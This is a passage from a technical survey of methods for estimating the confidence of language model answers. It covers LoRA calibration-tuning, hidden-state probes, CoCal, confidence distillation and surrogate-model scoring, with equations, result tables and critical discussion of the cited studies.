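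Because W never changes, dropping the second term restores the original model exactly. The developer can therefore leave the adapter off while the model answers and switch it on to score the finished answer. The answers stay the same as before tuning, including any mistakes, and the developer doesn't need to store a second full model. Scoring requires an extra pass over the question and answer with the adapter on. Kapoor and colleagues consider the switching a limitation and would prefer one set of weights that both answers and scores.

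### Why a yes-or-no label can teach a probability

No label in the training data is ever 0.7, yet the tuned model can learn to output 0.7 where that is the right score, much as P(IK) learned the share of right samples. Suppose the evaluator cannot tell 100 answers apart, and 70 of them are correct. It has to give them all the same score p, so its average log loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

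The derivative of the loss, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The training updates balance at the same point. In each step, a right answer pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong one pushes it down in proportion to p. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the upward push at p = 0.9 totals 70 × 0.1 = 7 and the downward push totals 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the score falls. At p = 0.7 both total 21, and the score stops moving.

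The same holds for any share q in place of 0.7. Cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the true share of correct answers among the cases the evaluator can't tell apart.

This argument assumes unlimited data from the same source as the later questions, and real training meets neither condition. A large model can learn to recognise individual training answers. Each answer then forms a group of one, whose share of correct answers is 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move towards those extremes. The risk is considerable here because 10,000 training steps of 32 examples amount to about 16 passes over 20,000 answers. Overconfidence also appears when developers use LoRA to teach a model the answers themselves. In one comparison in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), standard LoRA had an ECE of 0.113, while a version that treats the adapter's weights as uncertain had an ECE of 0.053 at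 the same accuracy.

To limit the drift, Kapoor and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model. It compares the original next-token distribution P with the tuned one Q over the tokens of the answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, and neither order worked as well as the symmetric version. Across the six models, the penalty lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. The unpenalised models therefore ranked answers almost as well, but their confidence scores were much less well calibrated, as one would expect from overfitting.

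Small samples add noise even without overfitting. If the true share of correct answers is 0.7, the observed share typically differs from it by about 0.10 in a group of 20 answers and by about 0.02 in a group of 500. More data from the same source doesn't correct for a change in the questions. If answers that the evaluator can't distinguish are right 70% of the time in training but 40% of the time in use, a score of 0.7 is too high in use.

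### Three versions and the number of examples

Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs. "Probe" trains a small neural network on the frozen model's last-layer hidden states, after the model has processed the question and proposed answer. "LoRA" keeps this network and also trains adapters inside the model. "LoRA + Prompt" has no separate network and computes the score from the probabilities of "i" and "ii".

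They tested all three on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in a free-text form without the options. The paper plots the results but does not give the values. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple choice but not on free text, where LoRA + Prompt did clearly better. The frozen hidden states therefore contain useful information about correctness, but on free text the model needs fine-tuning before a small network can use that information well.

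Among the untrained methods, sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement gave well-calibrated confidence but ranked answers very poorly. Asking the model for a percentage ranked answers about as well as the weaker tuned versions did, but its calibration was poor even after temperature scaling.

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler baselines and came close to the results with 20,000. Gains became smaller after roughly 5,000. These figures apply to models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and a broad mixture of questions. A developer also needs held-out answers for temperature scaling.

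### Unfamiliar subjects, formats and tasks

The training mixture contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. On free-text questions, models tuned on multiple choice outperformed a probe trained directly on free text. On SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the tuned models gave lower confidence to the unanswerable ones than the untrained methods did. All of these tests use short factual questions, so they are stronger evidence that the tuning generalizes to new topics and wording than to new kinds of tasks.

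Programming was a bigger departure, since the training mixture had no code. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and test cases decided whether each one was correct:

| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, untuned prompt | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, untuned prompt | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
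| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. Llama 2's AUROC of 0.800 means little because it rests on two correct solutions. Its ECE of 0.464 is more informative. At 3% accuracy, that implies an average score between 0.43 and 0.50, although the model failed 60 of 62 problems. The tuned evaluator may still rank code usefully, but its scores need to be rescaled on graded code before anyone sets a threshold.

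LoRA models trained to answer questions, rather than to judge answers, also become less well calibrated as the test questions differ more from the training questions. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), a variant called C-LoRA, tuned on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA, had an ECE of 0.065 on that dataset. Its ECE was between 0.056 and 0.071 on other school science questions, but rose to 0.265 on chemistry questions and 0.303 on physics questions, where accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%.

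### What the evaluator learns, and whose answers it can score

A tuned evaluator could do well just by recognising topics on which the target model tends to fail. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the training data with incorrect options while keeping the original correctness labels, so that the labels carried information only about the question. Evaluators trained this way did about as well as the probe and much worse than those trained on the real answers. Question difficulty therefore explains a good part of the performance, and the match between question and answer explains the rest.

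In another test, an evaluator built from Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers more accurately than Llama 2 7B's own evaluator did. This counts against the idea that a model needs private access to its own knowledge to judge its answers, and it means developers can use an open model to score a closed model's answers. But Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so its advantage could hide some benefit of self-knowledge. The experiment covers a few small models and does not show whether a weak evaluator could score a much stronger model.

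### Do people use the scores?

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a study with 181 paid participants, about 20 for each variant of the task. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions with the help of an AI model's answers and, in some variants, a confidence score for each answer. In the main comparison, the answers came from Mistral 7B Instruct. Participants who saw the tuned evaluator's scores accepted high-confidence answers more often and low-confidence answers less often. Random scores had no such effect, and the untrained prompt's scores were too tightly clustered to help much.

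Average accuracy changed little, and mainly the weakest participants benefited. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could also judge the model's reliability without any scores. The study shows that people respond to informative scores, but its groups were too small and its feedback too quick to show how much better their decisions would be in ordinary use.

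### Later tests on newer models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, repeated calibration-tuning on four newer models, following the original recipe for the training data. They tested the evaluators on both forms of MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives averages across subjects:

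| Tuned model | MMLU: ECE | MMLU: AUROC | MMLU-Pro: ECE | MMLU-Pro: AUROC | Free text: ECE | Free text: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.628 | 0.215 | 0.573 | 0.088 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.121 | 0.648 | 0.204 | 0.566 | 0.094 | 0.693 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.082 | 0.565 | 0.178 | 0.543 | 0.108 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.229 | 0.563 |

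For the first three models, tuning greatly improved on the untrained prompt, whose ECE on MMLU was between 0.36 and 0.47. These tuned models' ECE roughly doubled on MMLU-Pro. Llama's accuracy helps explain why, since it answered 68% of the training questions and 64% of the MMLU questions correctly, but only 34% of those in MMLU-Pro. All four tuned evaluators had Brier scores above 0.27 on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than always giving a score of 0.5.

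Tuning barely changed Qwen2.5 32B's multiple-choice scores. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.440 before and 0.452 after, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method. The results also call for caution because Khanmohammadi and colleagues were testing calibration-tuning as a competitor to their own method, and several of their other baselines performed no better than chance. One of these, LoRA training on the same correctness question without the penalty, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55 on MMLU. Kapoor and colleagues got 0.702 without the penalty, though with different models, so the newer set-up may understate what tuning can do.

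Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, which takes less compute than changing the model's weights. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B with steering that used vectors representing whether a question is ambiguous. On AmbigQA, a set of free-response questions, some of which are ambiguous, steering lowered a smoothed version of ECE from 0.543 to 0.458, while LoRA lowered it to 0.127.

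The difference is large, but the comparison doesn't directly retest calibration-tuning. Nikas and colleagues trained the adapter on reference answers instead of correctness labels, and used the likelihood of the model's answer as its confidence. The adapter also changed the answers, raising their word overlap with the references from 0.554 to 0.628. Switching it off would restore the original answers, but using it only as a second-stage evaluator would require a separate test.

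## Reading confidence from the hidden states behind an answer

A probe is a small classifier that computes a confidence score from the hidden states the target model produced while writing the answer. It can therefore skip the extra pass that a fine-tuned evaluator makes over the question and answer, and it leaves the target model unchanged.

### The basic probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces its own hidden state, which the next layer takes as input, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's state. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The basic probe is a logistic regression on one such state h:

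$$c = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose h had only three numbers, (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), with weights (1.0, 0.6, −0.5) and b = 0.2. The sum is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67. To find w and b, the developer stores the hidden states behind a set of graded answers and minimises the log loss against the correctness labels.

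A linear probe can separate right from wrong answers only along a single direction in the space of hidden states. A neural network can use more complicated patterns, but it overfits more easily. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two on five open models with 600 graded answers from each subject area. On factual questions, the linear probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104, compared with 0.331 for the smallest neural network.

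The developer also has to choose a layer. In Kale's experiments, ECE was usually lowest around layers 16 to 24 and often rose near the end of the network. Other studies have found different best layers, so developers usually try several and keep the one that does best on held-out answers.

The last choice is which token's hidden state to read. Each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it, so the state at the end of an answer can carry information about the whole answer. Other common probes average the states of all the answer's tokens, and some read the state at the start of the answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on the first output token's states to predict whether six models had answered TriviaQA questions correctly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the predictions were right 78% of the time, compared with 73% for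 asking the model how confident it was in its answer and 57% for always guessing the more common label. For Llama 3 8B, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 79% for asking the model and 70% for always guessing "correct", the more common label.

### From true statements to generated answers

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an influential early probe that judged statements instead of answers. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not simply learn facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

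The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. The best layer's AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64%, because the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. Choosing a new threshold of about 0.88 on some of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The probe's ranking therefore carried over to these sentences better than the values of its scores did. GPT-4, a much stronger model, judged 84% of the sentences correctly from the text alone.

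Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, trained a probe on a model's own answers to questions. Their method, ActCab, applies one linear layer to the average of the last-layer states over the answer's tokens. The probe's training targets are average accuracies instead of labels of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. To compute these targets, the developer splits the training answers into groups and scores each answer with a probe trained on the other groups. Each answer's target is the accuracy of all the answers with similar scores. If an answer scores 0.72 and 64% of the answers between 0.7 and 0.8 are right, its target is 0.64, whether or not it is right.

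On five question sets with Llama 2 7B, ActCab had an average ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.080 with ordinary labels and 0.089 for LitCab, a method that adjusts the model's token probabilities. The averaged targets improved the Brier score much less, from 0.177 to 0.172. With unlimited data, ordinary labels would also produce calibrated scores, so the averaging probably helped because the training sets were small, with 397 to 2,000 questions each.

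### CoCal: learning from answers written during training

Training a probe requires many graded answers, which reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common training method, already produces. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program called a verifier marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the better answers more likely. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* introduced CoCal (Companion Confidence Calibration) in September 2026, which uses the same answers and marks to train a separate evaluator.

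The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for 120 steps. Each step used 256 questions with eight answers each, which makes 245,760 graded answers in total. For every answer that wasn't cut off by the length limit, the researchers took two vectors from the last layer, the hidden state at the final token and the average over all the answer's tokens. They joined these into one vector z of 8,192 numbers. A four-layer neural network converts z into a score c, and training minimises the squared error between c and a target t:

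$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - t_i)^2$$

The researchers stored the vectors and, after the run, trained the network on them in the order the model had produced the answers. The network has its own weights, so training it cannot affect the model's answers.

CoCal comes in two versions with different targets. The binary version uses the verifier's label. The group version gives a wrong answer 0 and a right answer the share of the eight answers that were right:

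| Answer | Binary target | Group target |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as were 6 of the 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right, but the only one of the 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The group target separates reliable successes from lucky ones, but it also lowers the scores. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between eight answers, six of which are right. Squared error is smallest when the score they share equals their average target. With binary targets, that average is 0.75, the true accuracy. With group targets, it is 6 × 0.75/8 ≈ 0.56. So only the binary version trains the score to match the probability that the answer is correct. The test results are consistent with this. On five sets of mathematics problems, the model's average accuracy was 63.8%, while the average score was 0.644 for the binary version and 0.593 for the group version.

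The table compares CoCal with other methods on these five sets. RLCR and DCPO are one-pass methods that use reinforcement learning to train the model to state its confidence. PostCal uses the same network as CoCal but trains it on new answers from the finished model.

| Method | Task accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal, binary | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| CoCal, group | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 |
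| PostCal, binary | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| P(True) | 63.8% | 0.343 | 0.859 |

RLCR and DCPO differed from CoCal most clearly in task accuracy, ending 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points below it. Both methods train the same weights to solve problems and to state confidence, and the researchers argue that the two goals interfere. CoCal's lead over RLCR in ECE is too small to mean much. Four of the five test sets have only 30 to 45 questions each, though the researchers sampled ten answers per question. RLCR had a lower ECE than CoCal on two of those sets, and on average after 80 training steps. CoCal's AUROC was higher at both points. The results were similar for the larger Qwen3-14B, where binary CoCal had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.090 and 0.857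 for RLCR.

Agreement among ten sampled answers ranked answers slightly better than CoCal did, but it requires ten generations. On a B200 graphics processor, one answer took 0.372 seconds on average and ten took 3.225 seconds, while CoCal's network added 0.199 milliseconds. (The generation times come from running 500 questions as one batch. A question run on its own takes much longer.)

The simplest input, a single hidden state, was good enough. On Qwen3-8B, the final token's state gave an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.900, and the average state gave 0.095 and 0.871. Layers from the middle of the network onwards performed about equally well.

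### Training the evaluator during or after reinforcement learning

CoCal and PostCal were trained on the same number of answers, but PostCal's had to be sampled separately, which took 14.2 hours. Training either network took about 15 seconds. CoCal also did better than PostCal on both ECE and AUROC in seven of eight comparisons with different amounts of training data.

This may be because CoCal learns from answers produced throughout training, including early stages when the model made more mistakes. PostCal learns only from the finished model's answers, which contain fewer errors, so it tends to give higher scores. The researchers note that the two sets of answers also differ in other ways.

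With binary targets, CoCal's AUROC was much higher than PostCal's on MATH-500 (0.912 against 0.754), slightly higher on one of the smaller sets, and slightly lower on the other three. CoCal's higher average AUROC therefore comes entirely from MATH-500. That difference deserves some weight because MATH-500 is the largest set, but it doesn't show that CoCal ranks answers better on mathematics in general.

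The gap was wider when the researchers applied the networks, trained only on mathematics, to five sets of factual questions. The model answered 31.1% of these questions correctly.

| Method | ECE on factual questions | AUROC on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCal, group | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| PostCal, group | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| RLCR | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.322 | 0.739 |
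| P(True) | 0.531 | 0.694 |

CoCal remained well calibrated on these questions, with almost the same ECE as on mathematics, but its AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.725. Part of the good calibration may come from the group targets, which push scores down and so suit a task with low accuracy. The average score was only 0.442 on WebQuestions, the set with the highest accuracy (57.1%).

Later training of the target model can also change its hidden states and make an existing probe less accurate. CoCal's AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 when it was trained on answers from one stage of reinforcement learning and tested on the model from another. Its results were less consistent on later versions of the model trained with RLCR, perhaps because that method adds a passage of reasoning about confidence and changes the hidden states more.

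### Predicting the after-answer score from the question

A score that comes after the answer can't help decide whether to generate the answer at all, so Kale looked for a way to get some of its benefit earlier. Kale prompted five open models for a confidence estimate before they answered and again afterwards, then trained one linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the "before" prompts and another on those at the end of the "after" prompts. This set-up needs an extra pass over the answer.

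The after-answer probe was more accurate than the model's stated percentage. Its ECE was lower by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics, and its AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07, respectively. The hidden states evidently contain information about correctness that is missing from the stated percentages.

Kale then trained a third predictor to reproduce the after-answer probe's scores from the "before" states alone, a method called future confidence distillation. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.) If tᵢ is the after-answer score for question i and ĉᵢ is the new prediction, training minimises

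$$L_{\text{distill}} = \sum_i (\hat c_i - t_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gets a question right but the after-answer probe scores the answer only 0.6. An ordinary probe would learn from the label 1, while the distilled predictor learns from 0.6, which indicates that the question was a borderline case. The table gives average AUROC:

| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
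|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, distillation closed between half and three-quarters of the gap. On factual questions, it also lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the after-answer probe.

A developer using distillation would still have to collect and grade a full set of answers. The distilled predictor beat an ordinary "before" probe with as few as 25 training examples, but the after-answer probe that supplied its targets had been trained on the full set of graded answers.

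Like P(IK), the distilled predictor gives every answer to a question the same score. This didn't matter in Kale's experiments, where the models always chose the most probable token and so gave only one answer per question, but it would matter for a model that samples its answers.

### Telling a wrong answer from a hard topic

A probe can score well without detecting anything about the answer. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 tax law questions right and 90 of 100 history questions right. A probe that detects only the topic could give every tax answer 0.5 and every history answer 0.9. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.74, close to some of the results above, but it wouldn't help a user decide which tax answers to trust.

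*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested how much probes add to what the question already reveals. The comparison classifiers used only features such as the question's words, its length, any year it mentioned and its subject area. One also used whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and under 20% of the recent ones, so this category alone was a good predictor of whether an answer was correct. Adding the hidden state improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over the best comparison classifier, a difference within the noise. Among the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

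With Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on samples of two other question sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These models are small, and Kazei took the hidden states before the answer began, so probes that read a finished answer may have more information to use. CoCal's scores before and after the answer support this, though on mathematics the question alone gave about three-quarters of the improvement in AUROC over chance.

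Kapoor and colleagues' probe also did no better than their evaluators trained on information from the question alone, even though it was applied to finished answers. A probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without a similar question-only comparison. The most direct way to test whether a probe's scores reflect the answer and not just the question is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether the correct ones score higher.

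### New tasks and new wording

A probe that has learned something general about correctness should work on questions unlike those in its training data. Recent tests find that it often does when the new questions require similar skills. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K's school math problems did almost as well on the harder OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse but still beat every baseline. For programming, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that performance drops much less between software domains within one benchmark than between different benchmarks.

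Probes lose more performance when the new data differs more from their training data. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared many kinds of probe inputs and found that hidden states were among the strongest on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on a different kind of task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested a related ability, separating successful from failed states in a model's written reasoning. Across 25 tasks, probes ranked states better than chance in 587 of 600 pairings of a training task with a different test task, but the typical result was modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

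Predictors can be poorly calibrated even when they retain some ability to rank answers. When Kale applied question-only predictors to a different subject area, their average ECE was between 0.55 and 0.63, with or without distillation. Neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any test set, so a constant score of 0.5 would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. CoCal, by contrast, was well calibrated on factual questions, perhaps partly because its training set was much larger and more varied.

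Changes in wording can also make probes less accurate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, negated them, changed their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Because the probes had trained on the altered text, the drop came from hidden states that separated true from false less clearly, not from a mismatch between training and test data. Retraining a probe on unusual text may therefore not restore its accuracy. P(True) declined even more steeply. The effect may be smaller when a probe scores a model's own answer, which is normally in fluent prose, but users' questions often contain typos and odd phrasing.

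Probes also need white-box access to a model's hidden states. The providers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't release these, so Kale could test the two models only through the confidence percentages they output. The companies that run such models can still train probes on them.

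## Borrowing confidence from another model's probabilities

When a commercial model doesn't provide token probabilities, a developer can use an open model's probabilities to score the commercial model's answers. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 gave users only text. They kept the stronger model's answer and took the confidence score from Llama 2, an open but less accurate model. Neither model needed extra training.

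### The surrogate score and the mixture

The experiments used multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 picks an option for question x, and Llama 2 separately picks its own. The surrogate score is the probability that Llama 2 gives to the option it picked:

$$C_{\text{surrogate}}(x) = p_{\text{Llama}}(\hat y_{\text{Llama}} \mid x)$$

If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 answers C with probability 0.62, the user receives answer B with a confidence of 0.62.

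The alternative was a one-pass score, in which GPT-4 wrote an answer and a number between 0 and 1 in the same output. These stated numbers were very coarse. Over all the test questions, GPT-4 used only eight different values, and it gave exactly 0.9 half the time. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore also combined the two scores:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{surrogate}}$$

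Here C_main is the answering model's stated confidence, and α is the surrogate's weight. Suppose GPT-4 gives two answers a confidence of 0.9, and Llama 2's probabilities for those questions are 0.8 and 0.4. With α = 0.001, the combined scores are 0.8999 and 0.8995. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to rank one answer above the other. A third answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 can score at most 0.8002, so it stays below both. A very small α breaks ties without changing the rest of GPT-4's ranking. With α = 0.4, the first two scores become 0.86 and 0.70, and the third answer could score as high as 0.88 and rank above both.

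### The 2023 results

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five answering models on twelve question sets, with up to 250 questions from each. Eight sets came from MMLU, and the others covered medicine, common sense, elementary science and common misconceptions. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. To compute it, one sorts the answers by confidence, measures accuracy on the most confident fraction c, and averages that accuracy over all values of c from 0 to 1. This area equals one minus the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

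The table gives averages for GPT-4. The last two rows are for a method by Miao Xiong and colleagues that samples GPT-4 five times per question and aggregates the stated confidences.

| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Accuracy-coverage area | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-4 | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Surrogate (Llama 2 70B) | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Mixture, α close to 0 | 83.0% | 0.692 | 0.173 |
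| Mixture, α = 0.4 | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated, five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Mixture with the five-sample score | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

Random scores would give an area equal to GPT-4's accuracy, 73.5%. Given its accuracy on each question set, a perfect ranking would reach about 95%. The best method closed only about half of the gap between the two.

The surrogate helped weaker models much more. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.514, and using Llama 2's probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.708. For GPT-4, most of the benefit came from breaking ties. Shrivastava and colleagues chose α = 0.4 by trying values from 0 to 1, and they don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose it, so the 83.4% may be slightly too high. The tie-breaking version doesn't need this tuning and did almost as well.

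All of these models are now obsolete, and current models may state their confidence better or worse than GPT-4 did in 2023.

### Why the area rose while AUROC barely moved

With the surrogate alone, GPT-4's accuracy-coverage area rose by 1.6 percentage points, while its AUROC rose by only 0.007. AUROC depends on how many right answers rank below each wrong one, but the accuracy-coverage area gives extra weight to wrong answers ranked near the top, because a wrong answer with the highest score lowers the accuracy at every level of coverage.

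Take four answers, two of them right, and rank them from most to least confident:

| Order | AUROC | Accuracy at 1, 2, 3 and 4 answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.50 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.58 |

Both orders have the AUROC of random scores, but a user who accepts only the most confident answer does far better with the second.

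The area also depends on how accurate the answering model is. Llama 2's probabilities ranked its own answers better than GPT-4's stated confidence ranked GPT-4's (AUROC 0.738 against 0.650), but Llama 2 had the smaller area (73.1% against 80.5%) because it got more questions wrong. AUROC is the better measure of the scores' quality, and by that measure GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the surrogate alone.

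The average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.648 on conceptual physics, but it fell from 0.720 to 0.617 on business ethics and also fell sharply on TruthfulQA. Llama 2 may have been confident about some of the misconceptions in the TruthfulQA questions, which would make its confidence a poor guide to GPT-4's accuracy.

### What transfers is question difficulty

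Llama 2 isn't given GPT-4's answer, so the surrogate assigns the same score to every answer to a question, right or wrong. P(IK) has the same weakness. It couldn't show up in the surrogate experiments because GPT-4 gave only one answer per question.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain the results by question difficulty, arguing that Llama 2's confidence can reflect how hard a question is even when the model can't answer it. As evidence, they report that better surrogates tended to succeed and fail on the same questions as the answering model. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version, the weaker surrogate. Differences between subjects can't account for the gains, because the researchers measured the ranking within each question set before averaging. Within a set, though, the score may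 still mostly reflect which topics are hard.

The ECE column fits this explanation too. On OpenBookQA, GPT-4 was right 94% of the time, but the surrogate's ECE was 0.370. With so few wrong answers, a calibration error that large must come almost entirely from scores that are too low. Llama 2's probabilities reflect its own chance of being right (it answered 81% of these questions correctly), so they need rescaling before anyone applies them to a stronger model.

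One alternative is to use Llama 2's probability for the option that GPT-4 chose. Suppose Llama 2 gives option C a probability of 0.80 and option B 0.10, and GPT-4 answers B. The published method scores this answer 0.80, while the alternative would score it 0.10. The low score is a useful warning if Llama 2 is right, but a false alarm if GPT-4 is. The paper doesn't test the alternative in its main experiments or its appendix, so we can't tell which would have worked better. From the two models' accuracies and the correlation of 0.39, we can estimate that only GPT-4 was right on about 22% of the questions and only Llama 2 on about 7%, so false alarms would have been common.

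### Surrogates that read the answer

Newer work does score the actual answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, pass the question and the finished answer through a second model and measure how improbable that model finds each token. For an answer of T tokens, their cross-model perplexity is

$$\text{CMP}(x,\hat y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{\text{second}}(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

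If the second model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1/0.34 ≈ 2.9. A higher perplexity suggests an error. The second model doesn't generate any text, so the score takes a single pass. Two answers to the same question get different scores.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, perplexity under the second model had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token-level uncertainty. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the answering model's own uncertainty was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). The next table compares three ways of using the second model, for pairs in which it was more accurate than the answering model by over five percentage points:

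| Signal from the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA, no documents | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| P(True) | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Whether its own answer matches | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The simplest signal was the best on all three sets: the second model answers the question, and its answer is checked against the first model's. This signal was far ahead on school mathematics, perhaps because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict whether or not the result is right. It is slower, though, because the second model has to write an answer instead of only reading one.

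Perplexity fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For Mistral 7B's TriviaQA answers, with documents supplied and Qwen2.5 7B as the second model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Perplexity can also be high because the wording is unexpected rather than because a fact is wrong. The second model was never less accurate than the answering model in these tests, so they don't cover the 2023 case in which a weaker open model scored GPT-4's answers.

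### Scoring tool calls and whole tasks

Many current systems are agents, which act by calling software tools or running code. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses an open model, usually Qwen3-32B, to score these actions. The open model reads the same context as the agent, plus the proposed action. The score is either the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct, or the likelihood it assigns to the values in the tool call.

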